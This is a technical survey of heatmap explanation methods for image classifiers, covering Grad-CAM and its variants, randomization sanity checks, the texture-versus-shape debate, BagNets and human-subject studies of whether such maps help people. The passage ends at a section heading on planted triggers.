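Cells A and B have their stripe and horse responses swapped, but their heat is the same. Cell A could lie on a striped sofa and cell B on a plain brown horse. Someone looking at the map couldn't tell whether this network recognizes zebras by their coat or their build, which matters a great deal for predicting its mistakes. In cell C, stronger evidence for the class masks some evidence against it. In cell D the two cancel, so the map shows no heat there, as it would for empty sky.

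Both weights are 2 only to keep the arithmetic simple. Whatever the weights, the heat fixes just one weighted combination of a cell's 2,048 responses, so the responses can still vary in 2,047 independent ways without changing the heat.

The example assumes that single channels respond to things people have names for. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this on several networks. They enlarged each channel's feature map to the size of the image, kept its strongest 0.5% of responses, and measured how well these overlapped with areas people had labeled with 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to parts and whole objects. Many channels matched a concept. One in GoogLeNet responded to both horses and dogs.

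Bau and colleagues also replaced the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older classifier, with random mixtures of them. The mixtures held the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. So the matches depend on the individual channels, not just on the information they hold together. The labels are still rough. An overlap of just over 4% was enough for a match, and even among the channels in that layer that people could interpret, human raters accepted only 71% of the labels.

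The ambiguity occurs in the network used to test CAM. Zhou and colleagues found that the channels with the largest weights for the class "Lakeland terrier" included one for dog faces and one for body fur, so heat on the dog's head could come from either.

One can instead add up the numbers over the cells within each channel. For ResNet-50 this gives 2,048 contributions, which again add up to the class score apart from the constant. They would show how much the stripes added to the score, but not where the stripes were. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) tries both kinds of sum on a photograph of a Labrador retriever, where a channel for floppy ears helped the classification, and calls both "extremely lossy". Leaving the numbers unsummed avoids the loss but gives a person far too many to look at.

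According to the review by Eshghi and colleagues, later methods in this family mostly keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change how they compute the weights or which layer they use. New weights can change which cells are hot, but the heatmap still doesn't show which channels made a cell hot.

### Why Grad-CAM reads the last layer

Grad-CAM's formula works at any convolutional layer, including earlier layers with finer grids, such as the 56 by 56 grid in ResNet-50. Selvaraju and colleagues tried earlier layers and got worse maps. In VGG-16 and AlexNet, the map for "tiger cat" marked the cat less accurately as they moved to earlier layers. In a 200-layer residual network, maps from the layers that share the last grid size located both the cat and the dog, but maps from earlier layers with finer grids did not.

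Grad-CAM works poorly on early layers mainly because their channels respond to simple patterns that occur in every class. An edge channel might raise the score for "tiger cat" along the cat's ear and lower it along the arm of a sofa, but Grad-CAM gives the channel one weight for the whole image. If the gradient is +0.3 in half the cells and −0.3 in the other half, the values average to zero and the channel drops out of the map. If the positive cells slightly outnumber the negative ones, the map highlights every edge of that kind, on both the cat and the sofa.

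Wall and colleagues show that, for a photograph of a goldfish, the map from their network's first layer traces edges, while the map from the last layer covers a general region. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes maps from early layers as noisy and less specific to the class. Layers after the last convolutional layer don't help, because they no longer have a grid. From 2021 onward, several methods combine early and late layers to get sharper maps.

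### How well the heatmap finds objects

Selvaraju and colleagues measured how well Grad-CAM locates objects under the rules of the ImageNet contest, which require the right class and a box in roughly the right place. They kept the parts of the heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. The table gives their results for VGG-16, and its last column is calculated from the first two.

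| Method | Wrong class | Wrong class or box, one guess | Wrong class or box, five guesses | Wrong box when the class is right, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 30.38% | 61.12% | 51.46% | 44% |
| CAM | 33.40% | 57.20% | 45.14% | 36% |
| Grad-CAM | 30.38% | 56.51% | 46.41% | 38% |

With one guess per image, Grad-CAM had a lower localization error than CAM (56.51% against 57.20%), but only because modifying the network for CAM had reduced its classification accuracy. When the class was right, CAM's boxes were slightly better, and CAM also did better with five guesses. Grad-CAM's large practical advantage was that it localized objects nearly as well without modifying the network.

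The test doesn't show much about whether a map depends on the class, because most ImageNet photographs contain objects of only one class. In a simpler version of the test, Grad-CAM's error was 59.65%. Ignoring the signs of the gradients reduced the error to 58.19% but made the maps look somewhat worse. Using guided backpropagation's rule at each ReLU reduced it to 59.14% but made the maps less specific to the class.

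To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of each photograph and recorded how much the score changed. They then ranked the patches by that change and calculated the correlation with each map's ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. Averaged over 2,510 photographs, the correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.208 for CAM and 0.254 for Grad-CAM, which is the highest of the three but still weak.

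### Guided Grad-CAM and the tiger cat's stripes

Selvaraju and colleagues were open about what their heatmap leaves out. On the photograph of a cat and a dog, it easily finds the cat, but they concede that it doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They attribute this to the low resolution, and their remedy was to add detail from a pixel-level map. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the heatmap to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map for the same class:

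$$G^c_{xy} = U(L^c)_{xy} \cdot B^c_{xy},$$

where $U(L^c)$ is the enlarged heatmap and $B^c$ is the guided backpropagation map. The result for "tiger cat" leaves out the dog and shows the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes in fine detail.

The stripes in a Guided Grad-CAM picture of a cat don't show that the network recognized the cat by its stripes, because guided backpropagation produces much the same edges for any class. Suppose a pixel on a stripe has a guided backpropagation value of 0.8 for every class. If the heatmap at that point is 0.9 for "tiger cat" and 0.1 for "boxer", the products are 0.72 and 0.08, so the whole difference between the two classes comes from the coarse heatmap. If the heatmap for "tabby cat" also covered the cat, its Guided Grad-CAM picture would show the same stripes.

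The stripes appear because they are strong edges inside a hot region. They may well have mattered to the network, but the picture would look much the same if the network had relied on the color of the fur instead. Guided Grad-CAM makes the first loss less visible but doesn't address the second, because neither of the maps it multiplies shows which channels raised the score.

### What the human studies measured

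Selvaraju and colleagues also tested their visual explanations on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first study, 43 workers looked at explanations of photographs that contained objects of exactly two classes, and chose which of the two each explanation was for. They were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. Guessing would give about 50%, so guided backpropagation didn't help the workers, while Guided Grad-CAM helped moderately.

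In the second study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on photographs that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favored VGG-16. The average was +1.00 with guided backpropagation and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, so most of the preference for VGG-16 appeared without the heatmap.

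Participants in both studies saw the combined pictures but never the heatmap alone, so neither study tested what people learn from the blurry overlay that most Grad-CAM users now look at. The first study gives good evidence that multiplying a pixel-level map by the heatmap makes the map more specific to its class.

### When location reveals the pattern

A coarse map can be enough when the possible explanations lie in different places. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network that answers questions about pictures, and asked it for the color of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for "red" highlighted the lower part of the hydrant and the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap, so the location was a good clue to the color.

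In their most practical example, they trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It got 82% right on a more balanced set of test pictures. The maps showed that it relied on people's faces and hair. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the network had learned to use gender as a shortcut. The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping the number of pictures the same, and accuracy rose to 90%. The new network's maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

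This worked because a face and a stethoscope are far enough apart for a 14 by 14 grid to separate them. The map could not separate the face from the hairstyle, or show which feature of the face or hairstyle the network had used. The researchers didn't need to know, because any of those features would have revealed the same imbalance in the training pictures.

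## 2018–2019: Tests with randomized networks and altered textures

A map that outlines the right object looks convincing even if it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) illustrated this with an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no classifier or training data, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. They proposed damaging the network on purpose to see whether the map changes. Around the same time, other researchers altered the images to test whether classifiers rely on an object's shape or its texture.

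### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

The first test replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers. The network can then no longer recognize anything, so a map that reflects what it learned should change a lot. Adebayo and colleagues reset Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps from the last layer back to the first, and made new maps after each step. They also reset individual layers while keeping the trained weights in the others.

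The plain gradient map and Grad-CAM's heatmap both changed. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed at any step. Part of that result came from a bug in the code, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) reported in *When Explanations Lie*. The bug had kept these maps identical when the early layers were reset. But their own guided backpropagation maps also stayed the same when they randomized the last layer of VGG-16. That layer computes the class scores, so a map that doesn't depend on it can't explain why the network scored one class above another.

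Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. On SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look, its heatmaps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the guided backpropagation maps did.

With gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, but the signs of the values changed. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by their signed values, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they had reset the top layers. The outline remains because both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so a white digit on a black background stays visible even if the gradient is pure noise.

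For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they gave the assigned label for more than 95% of those pictures. The networks could do this only by memorizing, and they did no better than chance on new pictures. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps all differed from those of networks trained on the correct labels. The guided backpropagation map changed too, but it still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, so someone who saw only that map could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

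### Where Guided Grad-CAM's detail comes from

Even a single layer of random weights can draw edges. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network that applies one 3 by 3 kernel $w$ to a gray image, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them all up. Its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{m=-1}^{1}\sum_{n=-1}^{1} a_{i+m,\,j+n}\, w_{mn},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. In a smooth part of the image, neighboring ReLUs are all on or all off, so neighboring pixels get the same value. At an edge, some are on and some are off, which gives a different value. The map therefore traces edges without any training.

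Guided backpropagation roughly copies the image, and Nie and colleagues also checked which parts of a trained network shape that copy. With random weights throughout VGG-16, the map reproduced the fine detail of the whole photograph. With trained convolutional layers and random final layers, the map was almost the same as for the fully trained network. When they randomized a single layer of the trained network, the map blurred if it was the first convolutional layer but stayed clean if it was one of the last. Training therefore affects the map mostly through the early layers.

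Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine lines from guided backpropagation. Those lines appear even when the later layers have random weights, so most of the detail comes from the photograph, with some filtering by the early layers.

### Why some maps lose the class on the way back

Sixt and colleagues found that several other methods are also insensitive to the later layers, for a different reason. One is a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back in shares. This version divides each share in proportion to positive contributions only.

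Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its share to the unit directly below and 30% to the other. The score for "cat" starts entirely on the left unit and the score for "dog" entirely on the right:

| Layers passed | Shares for "cat" | Shares for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 |

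After five layers, the two maps are nearly identical. In general, each layer multiplies the shares by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, $C = c\gamma^{\top}$. For any starting vector $v$,

$$Cv = (\gamma^{\top}v)\,c,$$

so the result always points along $c$, and the class affects only its size. Software rescales maps before displaying them, which removes that difference too.

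Sixt and colleagues measured this in real networks by sending pairs of random signals back through VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With every modified method except DeepLIFT, the two signals ended in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means identical directions). DeepLIFT tracks differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When the researchers separated the two kinds of contribution, DeepLIFT's signals converged too, which is good evidence that the missing negative values cause the problem.

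The plain gradient and Grad-CAM don't have this problem. Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers were slow to notice the problem partly because most photographs in the standard datasets show only one kind of object. If a picture contains only a cat, a map that marks the cat for every class looks correct.

### Objections to the randomization test

A method can also fail the test because of the images used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that when an image shows a single digit on a black background, a map can reasonably mark only the digit, so the maps for a trained and a random network may both be correct and look alike. They argue that ImageNet images, which show single centered objects, may have a similar effect.

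They therefore built tasks in which the right map should differ from the map for a random network. In one task, a network had to classify a small photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, placed beside a distractor from another group, such as a baboon. The trained network was right about 77% of the time. Guided backpropagation passed this test because its map for the trained network marked only the espresso, while its map for a random network marked both pictures.

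This shows that its maps can depend on training, though the evidence is example pictures rather than measurements. It doesn't show that the maps depend on the class. Every class in that task came from the same group as espresso, so a network could learn to filter out baboons for all of them at once, and a map that was the same for every class would still pass the test.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The first is that noise improves a method's result. SSIM depends on how the values of two maps vary together, so two unrelated noisy maps have a similarity near zero. The plain gradient may therefore do well partly because it is noisy.

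The second objection is that randomizing a network's upper layers leaves its trained lower layers intact. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues also show that strongly active channels will probably still contribute strongly after randomization. The change can be even smaller in networks with shortcut connections. When the researchers randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

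They also ran a deletion test, replacing the 30 regions that each map ranked highest with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In Kavak and Wachinger's 2026 comparison, guided backpropagation also beat the plain gradient on deletion but did much worse on insertion. A map can also do well on deletion without depending on the class, because when the photograph contains one object, a map of its edges covers many of the pixels the network needs.

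Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass, which seems right. The stronger evidence against guided backpropagation is that it gives nearly the same map for two different classes in an intact network, and neither objection applies to that evidence.

### A cat in elephant skin

A map can pass every randomization test and still not show what the network responded to. The usual view in the 2010s was that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Part of the evidence was that pictures from deconvolution networks often show object parts. But this evidence is weak if the pictures are mostly filtered copies of the photograph, because a copy of a dog photograph would show the dog's ears whether or not the network responded to them.

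Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this view in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, giving convolutional networks (CNNs) images in which shape and texture conflict. They started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, such as animal skin or many bottles side by side. They combined these using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 cue-conflict images in 16 categories. All four networks had classified the original photographs correctly.

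In their best-known example, ResNet-50 classified an ordinary photograph of a cat as "tabby cat" with 71.1% probability, and a close-up of elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 81.4%. The researchers then replaced the cat's texture with the elephant skin. A person would still see a cat in the resulting picture, but the network classified it as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% probability, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

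People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The table counts only answers that matched the shape or the texture. A substantial share of answers matched neither, because many of the images were hard to recognize.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
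| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The preference for texture is not built into the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. It chose the shape 81% of the time. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) likewise found that how training images are altered matters much more than the architecture or the training objective. They could also identify an object's shape from the hidden layers of networks that classified mostly by texture. Finding a pattern in a network's channels therefore doesn't show that the decision depended on it.

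A heatmap also can't show whether the network relied on shape or texture, because both are in the same place. Suppose the heatmap for "Indian elephant" is bright over the cat in elephant skin. The network may have recognized the skin, or it may have mistaken the cat's body for an elephant's. A sharper heatmap might not settle the question, because it could trace both the wrinkles and the outline. The experiment can separate the two explanations because the researchers also showed the network the cat and the skin on their own.

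In this artificial image, heat far from the cat would suggest that the classifier responded to texture, because style transfer also adds elephant skin to the background. In a real photograph of an elephant, the skin covers only the animal, so the heat's location could not give the same hint.

### Classifying an image from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can classify without seeing any large shape. They replaced most of the 3 by 3 kernels in ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 kernels, which keeps the receptive fields small. The resulting networks, called BagNets, look at patches 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. They score each patch $p$ separately for every class and average the scores over all $N$ patches:

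$$S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} s_c(p).$$

A BagNet can use what is in each patch but not how the patches are arranged, so in principle a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

With 33-pixel patches, each about 2% of the image, the network had the right class among its top five predictions 87.6% of the time. With 17-pixel patches, it did so 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%. Most ImageNet photographs can therefore be classified without information about the object's overall shape.

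BagNet heatmaps are also unusually informative, because each score comes from a known patch of at most 33 by 33 pixels that one can cut out and look at, whereas a cell in a ResNet-50 heatmap can depend on the whole photograph. Brendel and Bethge collected the patches with the highest scores for each class. For the tench, a large fish, many showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the training photographs hold up their catch. BagNets recognized book jackets by their lettering, and so confused them with T-shirts and websites.

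A patch shows much more than a highlighted heatmap cell does, but it doesn't fully settle which feature mattered. The network could have responded to the fingers' shape, their color or the green background. A 33-pixel patch can also contain a beak, an eye or a letter, so BagNets show how well a classifier can do with small features in general, not just with texture.

These explanations apply to BagNets, and other networks may work differently, but Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16 is quite similar. When they scrambled photographs in a way that keeps local patterns but destroys the overall arrangement, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled pictures much harder. When they masked several parts of an image at once, VGG-16's class score fell by close to the sum of the drops from masking each part alone, at least for parts more than about 30 pixels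 apart. Deeper networks departed further from this pattern, so they probably make more use of how parts fit together.

BagNet heatmaps were good at finding the regions that matter to deeper networks. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 highest-ranked squares of 8 by 8 pixels in each heatmap, about 13% of the image, and measured ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class. It fell to 0.263 with the heatmap from the BagNet that uses 17-by-17-pixel patches, but only to 0.492 with Integrated Gradients and 0.528 with the plain gradient, even though both of those methods had full access to ResNet-50's weights.

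### Texture or small shapes?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion of Geirhos and colleagues. They argue that the transferred "texture" also carries color and small shapes and fills the background, so the image contains much more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. The buttons people clicked also showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

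*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture around the object, without changing the networks, raised their measured preference for shape about as much as training on repainted images did.

Burgert and colleagues also object that testing a network on conflicting cues shows which cue it favors, but not how much it relies on either one in an ordinary photograph. They therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and disrupted local shape the same way with a 6 by 6 grid. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each network kept, along with results for 20 people.

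| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |

They conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The result also varies with the kind of image. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost much more accuracy when texture was weakened, and many of those trained on medical images depended heavily on color.

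A network that used only small patches could also lose most of its accuracy when images are shuffled in a 6 by 6 grid, so the 28% figure is weaker evidence against the BagNet results than it may seem. The pieces are about 37 pixels wide, and only about 2% of all possible 33-pixel patches lie entirely within one piece. Shuffling cuts through nearly all the others and adds artificial edges.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the original images. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes allowed as answers, convolutional networks identified the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. Restricting the answers to the test's own categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%. This change alone raised the share of shape answers, among those that matched either shape or texture, from about 16% to 40%. The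 ratio also doesn't show how well a network recognizes either cue, since 8% for shape and 2% for texture gives the same ratio as 80% and 20%.

The most direct reply to Burgert and colleagues came in July 2026. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that shuffling may simply destroy more useful information than smoothing does. If so, a larger drop in accuracy doesn't show that a network relies more on shape. They wanted to compare alterations that do equal damage, so they measured how well a fixed set of simple image features separates the categories. With $J$ for the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage is

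$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If an alteration reduces $J$ from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues used blurring to weaken texture and smooth warping to disrupt shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

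That conclusion depends on whether the simple features measure damage fairly, and on what blurring removes. By the researchers' own measurements, a typical blur reduced one measure of edge structure to 57% of its original value, while the filter Burgert and colleagues used kept it at about 86%. Blurring therefore removes many of the small contours that Burgert and colleagues would count as local shape. A heavy reliance on fine detail could explain both sets of results, and the disagreement would then be partly about whether to call that detail texture or shape.

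## From 2020: Do heatmaps help people understand a classifier?

Randomizing a network can show whether a map depends on the network, but not whether a person learns anything from the map. The human studies in the original Grad-CAM paper used only its sharpened pictures, not the plain heatmap. From 2020 onward, several groups gave people maps and a task with a right answer, such as predicting the classifier's output or finding a flaw the researchers had planted. The maps helped with some tasks but not others, depending largely on whether knowing the location of the evidence was enough to work out the answer.

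### Predicting what the classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answer for a new picture, even when that answer is wrong. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps help people do this, using 1,150 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw five pictures with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, one kind of heatmap. The worker then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new pictures without heatmaps, and went through this cycle three times. One group never saw a heatmap. Another saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture, made without the classifier, to account for the possibility that any colored overlay makes people pay closer attention.

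There were three tasks, each with about 240 workers after screening. In the first, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by shape, so people had to notice details such as veins and edges. In the third, a ResNet-50 distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, and it had misclassified half the pictures shown. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a method that did significantly better than no heatmap.

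| Heatmap shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Made without the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82%* | 83% | 54% |
| Occlusion (covers patches and records the change in score) | 75%* | 83% | 55% |
| SmoothGrad | 74%* | 85%* | 56% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83%* | 59% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85%* | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |

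Grad-CAM was by far the most useful method for the huskies and wolves. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

Deletion scores, which measure faithfulness, were no worse for the foxes, so unfaithful maps don't seem to explain why the maps didn't help there. In the two tasks where maps did help, the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. Colin and colleagues found that usefulness was better predicted by how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes look. Snow and grass look different, so a person who learns that the classifier uses the background can predict its answers. If a map is bright over a fox's ears, the person still doesn't know whether the classifier responded to their width or their pointed tips. On this account, the maps show which part of an image the classifier uses but not what it responds to there, and making them more faithful wouldn't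 help.

The account fits the results well, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differ in their classifiers and in how familiar the pictures are. The fox classifier's mistakes may follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples, even with a better explanation.

### Spotting the classifier's mistakes

People more often hope that a heatmap will help them notice when a classifier is wrong. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 people, on Grad-CAM, BagNet and two methods that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM on a classifier of bird species, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

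In a harder task, people saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, each for a different class, with the class names hidden. They had to pick the heatmap for the correct class and the one for the class the classifier had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time for each.

| Grad-CAM heatmaps | When the classifier was right | When the classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: picked the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% |
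| Birds: picked the classifier's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet: picked the correct class | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet: picked the classifier's choice | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the bird classifier was wrong, people could identify its choice more than half the time, but they identified the correct class about as often as they would have by guessing. The heatmaps gave them some information about which class the network preferred but very little about whether it was mistaken. The heatmaps could still be faithful, since a faithful map of a mistaken decision highlights the evidence that led to the mistake. To catch the error, a person has to judge whether that evidence is good, which is hard without knowing what the evidence is.

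*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for using detailed ratings of vague qualities, which people judge very differently, and for not showing values that the models use. These objections concern the two methods based on parts of training photographs, and are much weaker against the task of choosing among four heatmaps, because that task has a right answer.

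Even so, people liked having explanations. They would give up explanations only for a classifier that was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heatmaps with a simpler explanation, the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. They asked 320 people to accept or reject the labels a ResNet-34 gave to photographs. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence, and most groups also saw one kind of explanation. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had ordinary mistakes, and a third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them very slightly to make the network fail.

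| Shown besides the label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation (searches for the pixels that best support the class) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Outline of the most noticeable object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

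Grad-CAM made almost no difference to accuracy on this mix. The researchers also estimated accuracy on ImageNet's natural mix, where most labels are right and no photographs are adversarial. By this estimate, people who saw heatmaps decided correctly up to 88.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the confidence. But the map made without the classifier also improved accuracy, so at least some of the benefit doesn't require any information about the classifier.

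The training photographs helped because they gave people something to compare the image with. In one example, the network labeled a bee-eater as a "lorikeet". Photographs of lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks, which exposes the mistake. Grad-CAM often highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong.

For dog breeds, which most people don't know well, the similar photographs made decisions significantly worse on the full mix. On unaltered dog photographs alone, the similar photographs gave the best result, 82.9%, slightly above the 81.1% the network reached by itself with a confidence cutoff. The harm came from the adversarial pictures, where the examples often showed a nearly identical breed and people accepted the wrong label.

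Nguyen and colleagues measured whether the person and the network together get the label right, which isn't quite the same as whether the person understands the network. For example, three photographs of lorikeets may just teach people what a lorikeet looks like. The researchers repeated the test with 11 machine-learning experts. The six who saw similar photographs did better than the five who saw Grad-CAM (76.7% against 68.0%), but these groups are too small to be strong evidence.

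Both teams also tested whether a heatmap that locates the object well is more helpful. Kim and colleagues found almost no relation between localization scores and people's confidence in a prediction. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.22 between localization scores and correct decisions.

### Finding a false cue that nobody mentioned

Developers often use maps to look for false cues, which are features that happen to go with a class in the training pictures but have no real connection to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified pictures of empty sky and bamboo as "bird" and "dog" 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds, and the maps marked the background.

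In the user study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They looked at predictions and maps and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each network. A sound network got median ratings of 4 with the plain gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. A network that relied on the background got 2, 2 and 3. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps therefore made people doubt the flawed network, though some still recommended it. People were much firmer in rejecting a network trained on wrong labels, but they mostly relied on its predictions rather than the maps.

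A harder and more realistic case is a cue that the developer doesn't suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using radiographs of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three cues to the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into that class.

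When the tag was in the picture, the maps marked it. On the SSIM scale of visual similarity, the flawed network's plain gradient maps of hand radiographs scored 0.65 against an ideal map that shows only the tag. Maps from a sound network that ignored the tag scored 0.56. On the dog photographs, the sound network scored higher than the flawed one, 0.76 against 0.71. A bright tag on such a map therefore doesn't show that the network relies on it. Changing the tag and rerunning the network would be a much better check.

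When an image had no tag, even a perfect map could not mark one. The flawed and sound networks gave rather different maps for these images, with a similarity of 0.37 for the plain gradient on hand radiographs. But a reader could not tell from the differences that a tag was involved, or which network was flawed.

Blur was harder still, and the researchers couldn't reliably detect it from the maps even when they knew to look for it. A hospital tag is a small object with nothing else there, so its location is enough to identify it. A blurred background also has color, texture and shapes, so even a map that marked the background perfectly wouldn't identify the blur.

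In the 2022 study, 200 people also rated dog-breed networks on the same 5-point scale. The researchers warned half of them about possible false cues. Without a warning, people gave the flawed network a median of 4 when they saw no explanation and 3 when they saw SmoothGrad maps, so the maps made them somewhat warier. With a warning, the medians were the same, but the difference was not statistically significant. The only group to reject the flawed network, with a median of 2, had received both a warning and a concept-based explanation. This type of explanation measures how much a concept named by the user affects the class.

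Neither user study included Grad-CAM, whose smooth heatmap might make a tag easier to notice than a speckled pixel map. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It introduces a way to score different kinds of explanation on unknown cues and argues that some may be effective. But even if an explanation differs measurably between a sound network and a flawed one, it may not help a person find the flaw.

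### A benchmark with planted triggers

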